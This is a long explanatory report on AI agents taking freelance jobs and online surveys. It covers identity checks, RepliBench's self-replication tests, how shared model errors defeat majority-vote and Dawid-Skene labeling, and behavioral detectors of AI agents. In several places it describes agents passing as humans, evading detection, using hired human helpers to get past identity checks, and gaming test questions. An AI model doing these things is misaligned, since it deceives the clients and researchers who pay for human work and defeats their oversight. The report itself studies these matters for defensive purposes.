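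For now, recruiters can pay real people to appear on camera, which may be why they go to the trouble of finding helpers. Gerut describes how Aidan Raney, a security expert, answered a Fiverr profile run by North Korean recruiters and pretended to be interested. Several men, all calling themselves Ben, explained that they would do nearly all the work while he attended the video meetings and passed on 70 percent of his salary. During a job interview with a US government contractor, they typed answers onto his screen, and the company offered him $80,000 a year. Even the best deepfake detector would have found nothing wrong, because Raney showed his own face.

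Simic also thinks that even a small obstacle often makes such recruiters look for easier targets. He has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells such obstacles, but the idea is plausible and fits the numbers above. A check can deter them without being unbeatable if it makes an account cost more than a typical job will earn. A good deepfake would weaken this deterrent more than rental does, because one operator could reuse the same tool for a hundred invented people, and each repeat scan would cost almost nothing. But on Upwork the name on the payout method has to match the ID, so to get paid, the operator would also need a bank or payment company to accept each invented identity.

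### Could an agent open an account by itself?

Identity checks should help most against an agent with no human operator. AI safety researchers are interested in this case because they worry about systems that keep running after their developers have lost control of them. Such a system would have to rent computers and would need an income to pay for them. Freelance work is an obvious candidate because it is done entirely online and pays for skills that agents already have.

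*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication by AI models into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's files out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and staying there. The institute tested five leading models. They could do many of the individual steps, such as renting computers from a cloud provider, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of spreading on their own at the time. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is better evidence of which steps are difficult than of how difficult they still are.

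Aurora's *I'm an Autonomous AI Trying to Earn a Living on the Internet*, which is presented as a first-hand account, describes an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus that had a computer, a budget of £200 and permission from its creator to do as it pleased. Within 48 hours it had built 14 data collection services and applied to nine publications that pay for articles, but it had earned nothing. Upwork required video verification, other sites required identity documents, and most platforms for short-term work required a phone number, which the agent didn't have.

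This is one undated anecdote, and an outsider can't tell how much of it the creator arranged or edited. Not every obstacle involved identity. The agent couldn't use Fiverr because its computer had no display, a problem that the browser agents now on the market don't have. The agent also accepted the checks as they were, and one willing to lie, or to pay someone to lie, might have got further.

The agent did find a website where AI agents could register openly and compete for a $1,000 prize in cryptocurrency. Such sites let an agent earn money without deceiving anyone about what it is, but they were small. One marketplace had 19 agents and only four requests for work.

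An agent may be able to get around an identity check by having a person pass it. An agent that already had some money could recruit a helper by message, as the North Koreans do, and use that person's name, face and bank account. There is no public record of an agent doing this. If one did, the account would still lead to a real person, and a platform that blocked that person would cut off the income until the agent found another helper.

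Repeat checks would also catch an agent whose owner had died, lost interest or forgotten about it, even though its documents and payout account would still be in order and its clients might be happy. Upwork would eventually ask for a new check, nobody would answer within seven days, and the agent could no longer bid for jobs or withdraw its earnings.

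## Do test questions and repeated answers still work when many workers are the same AI?

Test questions still measure accuracy, but a capable model passes them as easily as a person does. Asking several workers the same question is less reliable than before, because it corrects mistakes only if the workers make different ones, and accounts that run the same model make the same ones. Two such accounts can outvote a more accurate human worker, who then looks like the worst of the three.

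### What a majority vote assumes

Suppose the manufacturer from earlier sections gives each of its 2,000 customer comments to three workers, who label it as a complaint or not, and takes the majority answer. If each worker is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For workers who are 80 percent accurate, the sum is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The majority therefore gets about 208 comments wrong, while a single worker would get 400 wrong.

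The formula assumes that workers err independently, given the true answer. Good workers can still agree often because they are usually right, but a worker must be no more likely to mislabel a complaint when another worker has mislabeled it. People don't fully meet this condition either, since a sarcastic comment can fool several of them.

If all three accounts run one model and give identical answers, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. The manufacturer has paid three times for one answer. That answer also looks more certain than it is, because when three independent workers agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time.

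The damage to a batch depends on the share of accounts that run the model, s. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen workers are copies is 3s²(1 − s) + s³. Tests by Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of 4 percent for Prolific, at which copies would be the majority on about one comment in 200. The estimate for MTurk is 40 percent, at which they would be the majority on more than one in three. A few AI accounts therefore do little harm to an average batch, unless one operator sends all its accounts to the same batch.

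### How the Dawid and Skene method weighs workers

A majority vote treats a careful worker and a careless one alike. In 1979, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate even when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method later became a standard tool for paid online work, and the crowdsourcing company Toloka includes it in its software. For a yes-or-no task, a simple version works like this:

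1. Take the majority answer to each comment as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy as the share of comments on which they agree with the current guess.
3. Vote again, but give a worker with estimated accuracy p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A 90 percent worker gets a weight of 2.2 and a 60 percent worker gets 0.4. The new guess is a probability instead of a firm answer. If the votes for one answer outweigh the votes for the other by D, that answer is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), assuming that both answers are equally common.
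4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle. Agreeing with an answer that has a probability of 69 percent now counts as 0.69 of an agreement.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can also allow for a worker who labels too many comments as complaints.

Suppose one worker is 90 percent accurate, two are 60 percent accurate, and all three err independently. The majority is right 79 percent of the time. The best worker agrees with the majority on 82 percent of comments, and the other two each agree with it on 76 percent, so the first estimates put the workers in the right order. When the two weaker workers agree with each other and not with the best one, they still win the second, weighted vote by 2.3 to 1.5, but that margin makes their answer only about 69 percent likely to be right. Further rounds therefore lower their estimated accuracy until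 the best worker outvotes them. With enough comments, the labels end up about 90 percent accurate.

### When the better worker looks worst

Now suppose that two of the three accounts run the same model, which is 80 percent accurate. The third belongs to an honest worker who is 90 percent accurate and whose errors are independent of the model's. On average, the 2,000 comments divide as follows.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
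|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,440 | 160 |
| Model wrong | 360 | 40 |

The model has two of the three votes, so its answer always becomes the final label, and 80 percent of the final labels are accurate. Its two accounts agree with the majority 100 percent of the time. The human agrees on 1,480 comments, or 74 percent, and looks like the worst worker, despite being right in 360 of the 520 disagreements.

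The Dawid and Skene method makes the same mistake. It first estimates accuracy at 100 percent for the model's accounts and 74 percent for the human, so the model's answers win the next vote too, and nothing changes in later rounds. If the manufacturer rejects answers that disagree with the majority, the human's approval rate for this batch will be 74 percent. A few such batches could push an honest worker below the 95 percent approval rate that many clients might require, while the model's accounts build perfect records.

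Even if the manufacturer knew everyone's true accuracy, the two model accounts would still outvote the human. The human's vote would have a weight of 2.2 and each account's vote a weight of 1.4, so the accounts would win by 2.8 to 2.2. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI annotators, two of which are closely related. A formula that uses each annotator's true accuracy but treats them as independent picks the wrong label. The manufacturer would have to know that the two accounts are copies and count them as one vote. The human would then win by 2.2 to 1.4, and the labels would be 90 percent accurate.

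The same failure occurs with real models. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to 13 AI agents built on five models. Six agents were variants of one weak model and got 43 to 49 percent of 160 questions right. Four were variants of a stronger model and got 76 to 83 percent right. A majority vote got 62 percent right, but the Dawid and Skene method got only 50 percent. It rated the six weak agents as the most reliable, and its answers matched the weak agents' most common answer on almost 99 percent of questions. The method did slightly better than a majority vote on simulated agents that erred independently, so the shared errors caused the failure.

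Counting all agents built on the same model as roughly one vote raised accuracy to 72 percent. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gain was only about three percentage points. The correction also does worse than a simple majority vote when the largest group is the most accurate. When Berti-Equille added ten near-copies of the best agent, the simple majority vote improved from 61 to 81 percent, while the corrected vote stayed at about 71 to 72 percent. She found no way to tell from the answers alone whether a large group of similar agents was helping or hurting accuracy.

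### Do different models make different mistakes?

Operators won't all use the same model, but different models share many mistakes, which limits how much this variety helps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On the second, which had more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

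Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So as models improve, they will make fewer mistakes but may share a larger proportion of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a group of models is worth. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most often given by 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then k models are worth about

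k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. If φ is 0, nine models are worth nine votes, and if it is 1, they are worth one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The Dawid and Skene method did slightly worse, at 71 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. By a similar calculation, groups of ten people were worth about four to six independent votes. That estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests redundancy helps more with human workers.

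Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims and used the models' internal activity to determine which claims they accepted. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but both models in a pair still accepted about 9 percent of false claims in either case.

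Their paper also suggests a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A client can ask about the same thing in two opposite ways, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. This won't catch a model that gets both questions wrong, because its answers don't contradict each other.

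### Similar answers as a clue

The similarity that makes repeated answers less useful can also help a platform find accounts that run the same AI model. When labeling comments yes or no, two independent workers who are each 80 percent accurate agree on 68 percent of the comments, while two accounts running the same model may agree on all of them. In the exam experiment by Berti-Equille, comparing answers was enough to sort the agents by the model they used.

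Shared mistakes are better evidence that two accounts are copies than high agreement is, because two very accurate people will also agree nearly all the time. If the client includes 50 test questions, two independent workers who are each 80 percent accurate will both miss about two of them, while two copies of an equally accurate model will both miss about ten. Some questions confuse everybody, so the platform should also check how often other workers miss the same ones.

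Written answers contain more to compare. Xu and Malkin scored the answers to their drone survey for how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.535 among answers from suspected AI users and 0.347 among the others. The suspected AI answers were longer and typically covered four topics instead of one, but expressed them in more similar ways.

These averages can't establish that any particular answer came from AI. Still, in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign. Similarity is probably most useful when combined with evidence about how a worker behaves, such as their typing.

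### What test questions still measure

The client already knows the answers to test questions, so scoring them doesn't depend on agreement between workers. This makes them more valuable when many accounts may run the same model. In the example with two model accounts and one human, suppose the manufacturer asks 20 test questions. The human will get 18 right on average and the model 16. The human will score higher about 75 percent of the time, tie 12 percent and score lower 13 percent, whereas a majority vote would rank the human last every time.

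Berti-Equille found that 20 known answers were also enough to beat every method of combining votes on three of her four sets of questions. On the 160 exam questions, using the agent that scored best on 20 of them gave 80.5 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for the corrected vote.

A good test score doesn't show that a person did the work. According to Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, good test questions have clear, objective answers, look like the rest of the task and rarely appear twice for the same worker. A model that can do the task can therefore answer them too.

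Under the default settings of Figure Eight, a microtask platform, test questions would keep out workers who guess but let in most accounts that run a decent model. Each page had nine ordinary tasks and one test question, and workers had to stay at or above 70 percent accuracy on the test questions. A worker could see at most 19 of them in one job. If all 19 were yes-or-no questions, a worker who guessed would pass 3 percent of the time, a model with 80 percent accuracy would pass 84 percent of the time, and a human with 90 percent accuracy would pass 99 percent of the time.

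Test questions also tend to miss rare but systematic errors. Suppose one comment in 20 is sarcastic and the model misreads every sarcastic comment. A random set of 20 test questions will contain only one on average, so an otherwise reliable model will pass easily. Its accounts will then all mislabel the same 100 comments. If most of those comments concern one product, the manufacturer may wrongly conclude that customers like it. A client that suspects such a weakness can include more of the difficult cases in the test.

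Workers can also try to identify the test questions. Good test questions are expensive to write, so clients reuse a small set, and each appears more often than an ordinary task. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who pooled information about the tasks they had seen could often recognize the test questions. In simulations based on real jobs, workers who concentrated on those questions needed between a fifth and half of the usual time and still stayed above the 70 percent threshold.

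These simulations assumed that every worker colluded. If only one in ten had, the time saved would have been negligible. When Checco and colleagues showed real workers which questions were tests, the workers spent more time on those but didn't neglect the rest. An operator with many accounts in one job wouldn't have to persuade anyone to cooperate, but it would also have less reason to cheat this way, since a capable model can answer all the questions at little cost.

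### When the right answer isn't enough

An AI worker may serve the client well on tasks with a right answer. If a model labels 95 percent of the comments correctly, three copies of it still do better than three independent people who are each 80 percent accurate. The manufacturer gets good labels, even if it overpays for them. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that AI use is less of a concern when the task is to look up facts.

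In opinion surveys, the variety of answers is part of the result. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, about 30 percent of the answers not suspected of AI use asked drone operators to delete people's data, compared with 11 percent of suspected AI answers, though part of the difference may again come from the platforms. If AI wrote 40 percent of the answers in such a survey, the researcher would report that about 22 percent of people wanted deletion. Collecting more answers from the same mix of people and AI wouldn't correct the result.

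Human preference data falls between these two cases. To train a language model to give answers people prefer, a developer may show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a 2025 paper, proposes checking these workers with comparisons whose right answer is highly certain. But models do well on clear comparisons too. The nine models Kohli tested chose the right answer in 93 percent of cases on a standard set. A worker who passes may therefore be a model, and the test reveals little about close calls, where a developer most needs to know what people prefer. If several copies of a model give the same answer to a close call, their agreement will look like a strong human preference.

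Using AI to label training data also makes it harder to correct a model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that the graders gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. A hidden AI worker who labels training data can approve the errors that the developer is paying people to find. Developers who choose to use AI graders know which model they are using and can test its weaknesses. But if they think a hidden AI worker's labels come from people, they may use those labels to check their AI graders, and the errors that both share will go unnoticed.

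This has already happened at companies that supply or use training data. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contractors flooded a Scale AI program with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many of them still got paid. The program was supposed to have experts train Google's AI. The spam included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

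OpenAI has had similar trouble. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to improve the company's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that internal rules prohibited ChatGPT and even the writing assistant Grammarly. They also prohibited AI detectors, so contractors reviewing other people's work couldn't use one to check for AI writing.

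## Can platforms detect AI workers by how they behave?

Survey platforms can detect AI workers by their behavior, at least for now. They can record how a participant types, pastes and moves the mouse, and in recent tests the best detectors caught every ordinary AI agent while wrongly flagging few people or none. But companies that sell detectors ran most of these tests. And where AI agents are rare, even a small error rate means many of the flagged accounts belong to honest people. Freelance platforms have a harder task, because most of the work happens where they can't see it. They also allow AI tools, so signs of AI use don't necessarily indicate cheating.

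### Checks that AI agents pass

An attention check tests whether a participant reads the question, and AI agents read every question. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave his AI agent 20 such checks from published research. He ran each check 300 times, each time assigning the agent a new persona with a random age, education, income and other traits. The agent made 10 mistakes in these 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent, and passed 18 of the 20 checks every time. The agent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is far weaker than today's best.

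Some questions meant to expose machines did no better. One told the participant to type 17 if human and the first five digits of pi if a language model. The agent always typed 17, and seven of nine other models also answered as a human would. A reverse shibboleth asks for something that AI models do easily and most people can't, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7 percent of these tasks. But some versions still work. A reverse shibboleth with several parts was the second most effective of the 12 tests that Zhang and colleagues tried on people and AI agents.

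Attention checks can remove a larger share of people than of agents. CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* describes a trial in which 91.6 percent of the agents' responses passed all four checks, compared with 88.4 percent of the people's. At those rates, excluding everyone who failed a check would remove about 115 people and one agent from a survey of 990 people and ten agents. The checks are still useful against careless people.

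According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice until recently was to have participants justify their answers in writing, because researchers expected to spot a bot's text easily. Detection software hasn't made AI text easy to spot again. Xu and Malkin cite research that found such software unreliable even on longer texts, and survey answers are short. In the drone survey, the median answer to one open question was 12 words long among participants not suspected of using AI, and 31 words among the rest. Two people who read the answers did fairly well, but they accepted 11 of the 46 participants whom other evidence had flagged and suspected six whom it hadn't.

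### Recording how an answer arrives

Xu and Malkin's best evidence of AI use was copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted even one passage of ten words or more. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting. Asking people directly whether they had used AI added little, because pasting had already identified 17 of the 19 MTurk workers in the ordinary survey who said they had.

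Nobody knows how accurate these signals are, because Xu and Malkin developed them on the same responses they were judging and couldn't find out who had used AI. Other evidence does support the signals. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, but only one of the other 153 did. Unflagged participants mostly named relatives, friends and performers.

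Blocking paste backfired on MTurk. As described earlier, many of the workers who couldn't paste gave useless answers or may have used AI anyway. Another problem was that 13.7 percent of their responses arrived without any keystroke data, which never happened in the other groups. Xu and Malkin suspect that these workers had altered or switched off the code that recorded their typing. The block also removed the signal that had worked best for detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin now advise researchers to allow pasting and record it, though they think a block might work better on other platforms.

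Keystrokes can provide stronger evidence than the style of an answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes three studies with 928 Prolific participants. A program flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared the keystrokes with the finished text to check whether the participant could have typed it, and confirmed that about 9 percent of participants were suspect. A mismatch shows that the text came from somewhere else, but not that AI wrote it.

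Typing patterns also can't show whether a worker used AI to answer a multiple-choice question. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions on a research platform. In half of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, workers used it for questions with a limited set of answers, which the platform's AI-text detector didn't cover. Workers who used ChatGPT were almost always paid, even when the study's instructions prohibited its use.

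### When agents identify themselves

Some commercial agents make detection easy. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity attempt their survey 270 times. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times because the consent form showed that the survey was meant for people. Anthropic's Claude completed some versions but refused all 30 times when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version in seven of 30 attempts, each time choosing the option that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI.

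The survey ended by asking whether the participant had used AI. Claude and Perplexity's agent answered yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. When told to avoid detection, they mostly refused, and they completed only five of 20 attempts at the ordinary survey. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend that researchers ask participants not to use AI and then ask whether they did, since both steps take almost no effort.

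These questions should catch the store manager who lets his browser finish a survey. They are much less effective against an operator who builds an agent to take surveys. Westwood instructed his agent to respond as a person would, and it never identified itself as a machine.

### How good are the best detectors?

Prolific's check for AI agents, which looks for signs that software is operating the browser, made no mistakes in the company's own trial. The trial used a survey with seven detection methods built in (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Five agents, including one that Prolific's engineers had built to avoid detection, each completed the survey 25 times. About 125 people also completed it.

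The result is good advertising for Prolific, but the company's refund guarantee adds little support for it. Under the terms in Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, clients get credits only for submissions that this same check flags, so Prolific pays nothing when the check misses an agent.

CloudResearch relies heavily on mouse movements to detect AI agents. A person's cursor usually follows a slightly curved path, overshoots the target and corrects itself, while an agent's cursor tends to move in a straight line or an unnaturally smooth curve. CloudResearch combined these signs with typing and timing in a statistical model. The model caught all of the more than 500 agent responses and wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the more than 500 human responses. CloudResearch doesn't mention testing the model on responses that weren't used to build it, and without that test a model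 can seem more accurate than it is. The company also sells the detector, in its own survey software and as a screening tool for other companies' surveys.

In Prolific's test, a simpler form of mouse tracking caught 94 percent of agent runs and wrongly flagged 4 percent of people. Gordon warns that each survey needs its own thresholds, because the number of mouse movements depends on the survey's length and questions.

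Zhang and colleagues, who don't sell a detector, found similar results for ordinary agents. Their five best tests together caught every commercial agent that worked alone, as well as six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey. When a person helped the agent, the tests caught one commercial product only two thirds of the time, though a flaw in the survey may explain part of this. They never caught the expensive agent whose designer knew every test. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

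Outsiders can't verify a secret detector, but publishing its details would help operators evade it. Westwood made the first complaint about Prolific's detector. A blind test by a third party could avoid both problems. CloudResearch has organized one, *The Bot Olympics*, which offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that CloudResearch's systems can't detect. A team at MIT mixes 500 responses from people with 500 from agents, and publishes how many agents and people each detector flags. The plan is to repeat the contest every three months.

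In May 2026, CloudResearch expected results from the first round within weeks. *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), a July presentation for the company, still listed that round as under way, and no result appears to be public as of early December. An unclaimed prize would be some evidence that undetectable agents don't yet exist, but not the strong evidence CloudResearch argues it would be, because an operator whose agent was earning money undetected might prefer not to show it to a company that makes detectors. The people in the test also come from CloudResearch's own panel, so the false positive rate could be higher elsewhere.

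Results for one detector shouldn't be applied to others. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test that Resemble AI ran on six existing tools. Resemble AI says its own detector caught at least 98.8 percent of the same agents, but it didn't give the sample size or the share of people its detector flagged. The second omission matters more because a detector that flagged everyone would catch every agent.

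### How often is a flag wrong?

A perfect score in a small test doesn't rule out mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of people, the chance that it flags none of 125 is (1 − f)¹²⁵, which is 5 percent when f is 2.4 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, Prolific's check could wrongly flag anywhere from zero to about 2.4 percent of people. The same limit applies to the share of agents it misses.

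Even these limits hold only if the test cases were independent and typical. The people in the test were Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings, who may behave more predictably than others. The 125 agent runs came from only five agents, so they provide little evidence about other agents.

Small error rates matter because people vastly outnumber agents on most platforms. Suppose 10,000 people and agents take a survey, and 100 of them, or 1 percent, are agents. A detector that catches 99 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people will flag 99 agents and 99 people, so half of its flags will be wrong. In general, if agents make up a share a of participants and the detector catches a share s of them, the share of flags that are wrong is

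(1 − a)f / ((1 − a)f + as)

The table applies this formula to the seven methods in Prolific's test, assuming that 1 percent of participants are agents. The cognitive traps are visual illusions and similar tasks that AI models respond to differently from people. reCAPTCHA is Google's tool for scoring how likely a visitor is to be a bot.

| Method | Agent runs caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be wrong |
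|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% | 0%, if it really makes no mistakes |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 81% |
| reCAPTCHA | 96% | 7% | 88% |
| Cognitive traps | 100% | 29% | 97% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 98% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 98% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% | 98% |

If 1 percent of participants were AI agents, flagging people at random would be wrong 99 percent of the time, and flagging those who fail an attention check would be hardly more accurate. Mouse tracking is much more informative, but four out of five people it flagged would still be honest. Prolific's test of its own check is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.4 percent, and at that rate about 70 percent of the check's flags would be wrong.

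The check did better than that in real surveys. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, it flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from outside MTurk. Even if every flag was wrong, it wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of people. Honest people could still make up any share of those flagged, from none to all. The result also doesn't show how many agents the check missed, because a missed agent counts as a person.

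A second test can remove many of the wrong flags. Suppose the 198 flagged participants in the example take another test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, about 98 agents and one person will fail both. But the errors may be related, because someone who dictates their answers could both press too few keys and move the mouse unusually. Flagging everyone who fails any one of several tests increases the number of wrong flags. In the in-person group that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of the added tests flagged a few more people.

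In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent take a reading test in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing between two words. Their first detector, trained only on data from people, caught every agent run, but 65 percent of the runs it flagged were by people. Adding a second detector, trained on data from agents as well, removed all the errors. When the researchers told the agent to imitate the human patterns being measured, 90 percent of its runs were still caught, and no people were wrongly flagged. However, the second detector needed examples of agents to train on, which a platform won't have for an agent it has never caught.

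### What can a freelance platform observe?

Even if Upwork could see the manufacturer's translator paste text from a chatbot, the pasting would usually be allowed. To identify an undisclosed AI worker, the platform would have to show that no person did a substantial part of the job and that the client believed a person had.

Hourly contracts come closest to the conditions of a survey. Upwork's time-tracking app takes periodic screenshots and counts keystrokes and mouse clicks to show clients that somebody was working. The screenshots could expose a translator who uses a chatbot after the client has ruled it out. They are less useful if an agent is operating the computer, because the screen will show the manual and a growing translation whether a person or an agent is working. Counting clicks may not help much either. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, the people suspected of using AI clicked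 about 72 times on average and the others about 69. Those were people with chatbots rather than agents, but the path of the mouse seems to matter more than the number of clicks. Many of the jobs that agents do well, such as logos and sound effects, are often sold at a fixed price without time tracking.

A video call can show that a person exists and understands the work. The manufacturer could ask why the translator chose one German term over another, and an account owner who only lent their name might struggle to answer. But somebody else can type the answers onto the owner's screen, as in the North Korean cases. Calls also take time, so a 15-minute conversation is reasonable before a $2,000 project but not before a $50 logo.

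Speed is another possible clue. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, so an account that delivered five such projects in a day would have done 57.5 hours of human work. No freelancer could do that by hand, though one with good AI tools and a team might. Quick replies at all hours are weaker evidence, since an agency can answer messages in shifts. Slow work is also weak evidence that a human did it, because the participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others.

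Links between accounts are probably the most useful signal for detecting an operator who runs many accounts. Rothschild and colleagues point out that platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch can follow an account over time, check its devices and look for unusual patterns across all accounts. Freelance platforms can do the same and also have payment records. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants who appeared to have outsourced their answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

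One such link is weak evidence. If 1 percent of accounts are AI workers and a shared location is twice as common among them, finding one raises the probability that an account is an AI worker from 1 to 2 percent. Three unrelated signs of the same strength would raise it to 7.5 percent. A shared bank account would be much stronger evidence than a shared location, because housemates and colleagues rarely have their pay sent to the same one. But platforms can't use links to detect a translator who has only one account and hands every job to an AI agent.

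Upwork says it uses fixed rules and machine learning to check for malicious behavior when people create accounts, post jobs and send messages. In 2025 it introduced detection of unauthorized bots, but its transparency report gives no accuracy figures for that system. The system may be meant to catch bots that act on Upwork's own pages, such as one that sends hundreds of proposals, rather than AI agents that do the hired work. An agent that translates a manual on another computer leaves no traces of that work on Upwork's pages.

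### What mistakes cost honest workers

A freelancer whose account is wrongly closed can lose years of reviews, while a survey participant whose response is wrongly flagged may lose only a dollar or two. Upwork requires the models that judge whether job posts break its rules to be at least 90 percent accurate for minor penalties and 95 percent accurate for permanent account blocks, but these thresholds may not apply to detecting AI workers. Upwork says it uses identity checks and human review before permanently blocking a suspicious account that looks legitimate.

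Upwork doesn't explain how it defines accuracy, so the meaning of a 95 percent threshold is unclear. If 95 percent of blocks have to be correct, up to one in 20 blocked accounts could belong to an honest freelancer. But suppose the detector has to judge 95 percent of AI workers and 95 percent of honest freelancers correctly. Among 10,000 accounts with 100 AI workers, it would block 95 AI workers and 495 honest freelancers, so 84 percent of the blocks would be wrong. A detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 percent of these accounts, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare cases.

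Frequent checks make it more likely that an honest worker will be flagged by mistake. Gordon reports that Prolific's separate check for chatbot text wrongly flags 0.6 percent of the time. If such mistakes were random, an honest participant who went through 100 checks would have a 45 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. The mistakes probably aren't entirely random, so some people will never be flagged while others, perhaps because they type unusually, will be flagged repeatedly. A platform that closed accounts after a single flag would lose many of its most active honest workers.

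Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. In 2025, Upwork received 110,487 appeals against suspensions related to content moderation and granted 32,980 of them, or 30 percent. These cases involved clients as well as freelancers and all kinds of violations, so they don't measure errors in detecting AI. The 30 percent also isn't the error rate for all suspensions, because many people never appeal, and Upwork also grants appeals when the user clarifies something or when its policy has changed. Still, reversals are common even where a reviewer can read the job post or message in question.

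Staff review every appeal, and the median review takes eight hours, fast enough to save most contracts. But an accusation of hidden AI work would be harder to judge than one about a job post. A translator could offer drafts, notes or a version history, or answer questions about the text, but someone who typed a short translation straight into the final file might have nothing to show except the translation.

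## What could platforms and lawmakers change?

The most useful changes would tie more of freelancers' pay to how the work turns out, so that careless work would cost them money whether a person or an AI agent did it. This wouldn't help with surveys, where clients pay for a human answer. Personhood credentials, which prove that someone is a real and unique person, could limit how many accounts an operator controls, but people can lend their credentials to others. Few operators will declare their AI workers while clients pay less for AI work, and no law discussed here clearly requires freelancers to tell clients that AI did the job.

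### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves to a website that its holder is a person without revealing which one. The idea relies on two things that AI couldn't do in 2024, which were to pass as a person offline and to break the best cryptography. It works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks evidence that somebody is a real person, for example a passport or a visit to an office. It also checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before.
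2. The person stores the credential on a phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential by means of a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else.
4. The website also receives a pseudonym that works only there. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. Other sites see different pseudonyms and can't match them, even with the issuer's help.
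5. The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to prove again that it is theirs.

This would make it harder to replace a banned account. In the earlier example, an operator who could start over lost $269 and one who could never return lost $1,960, so a ban that applies to the person rather than the account deters much larger frauds. But Upwork already compares a freelancer's ID with their payout name and tax details, and the credentials' anonymity adds little there because the platform has to know whom it is paying. The credentials would be more useful for clients and survey participants. An operator who wanted twenty fake clients to review its work would need twenty people's credentials, while honest clients could prove they were real without uploading a passport.

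Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single institution has too much power over who can use the internet. But each additional issuer weakens the limit on accounts. If Upwork accepted credentials from five issuers, it couldn't tell when one person held a credential from each, so that person could open five accounts. An operator who wanted 100 accounts would need 20 helpers instead of 100.

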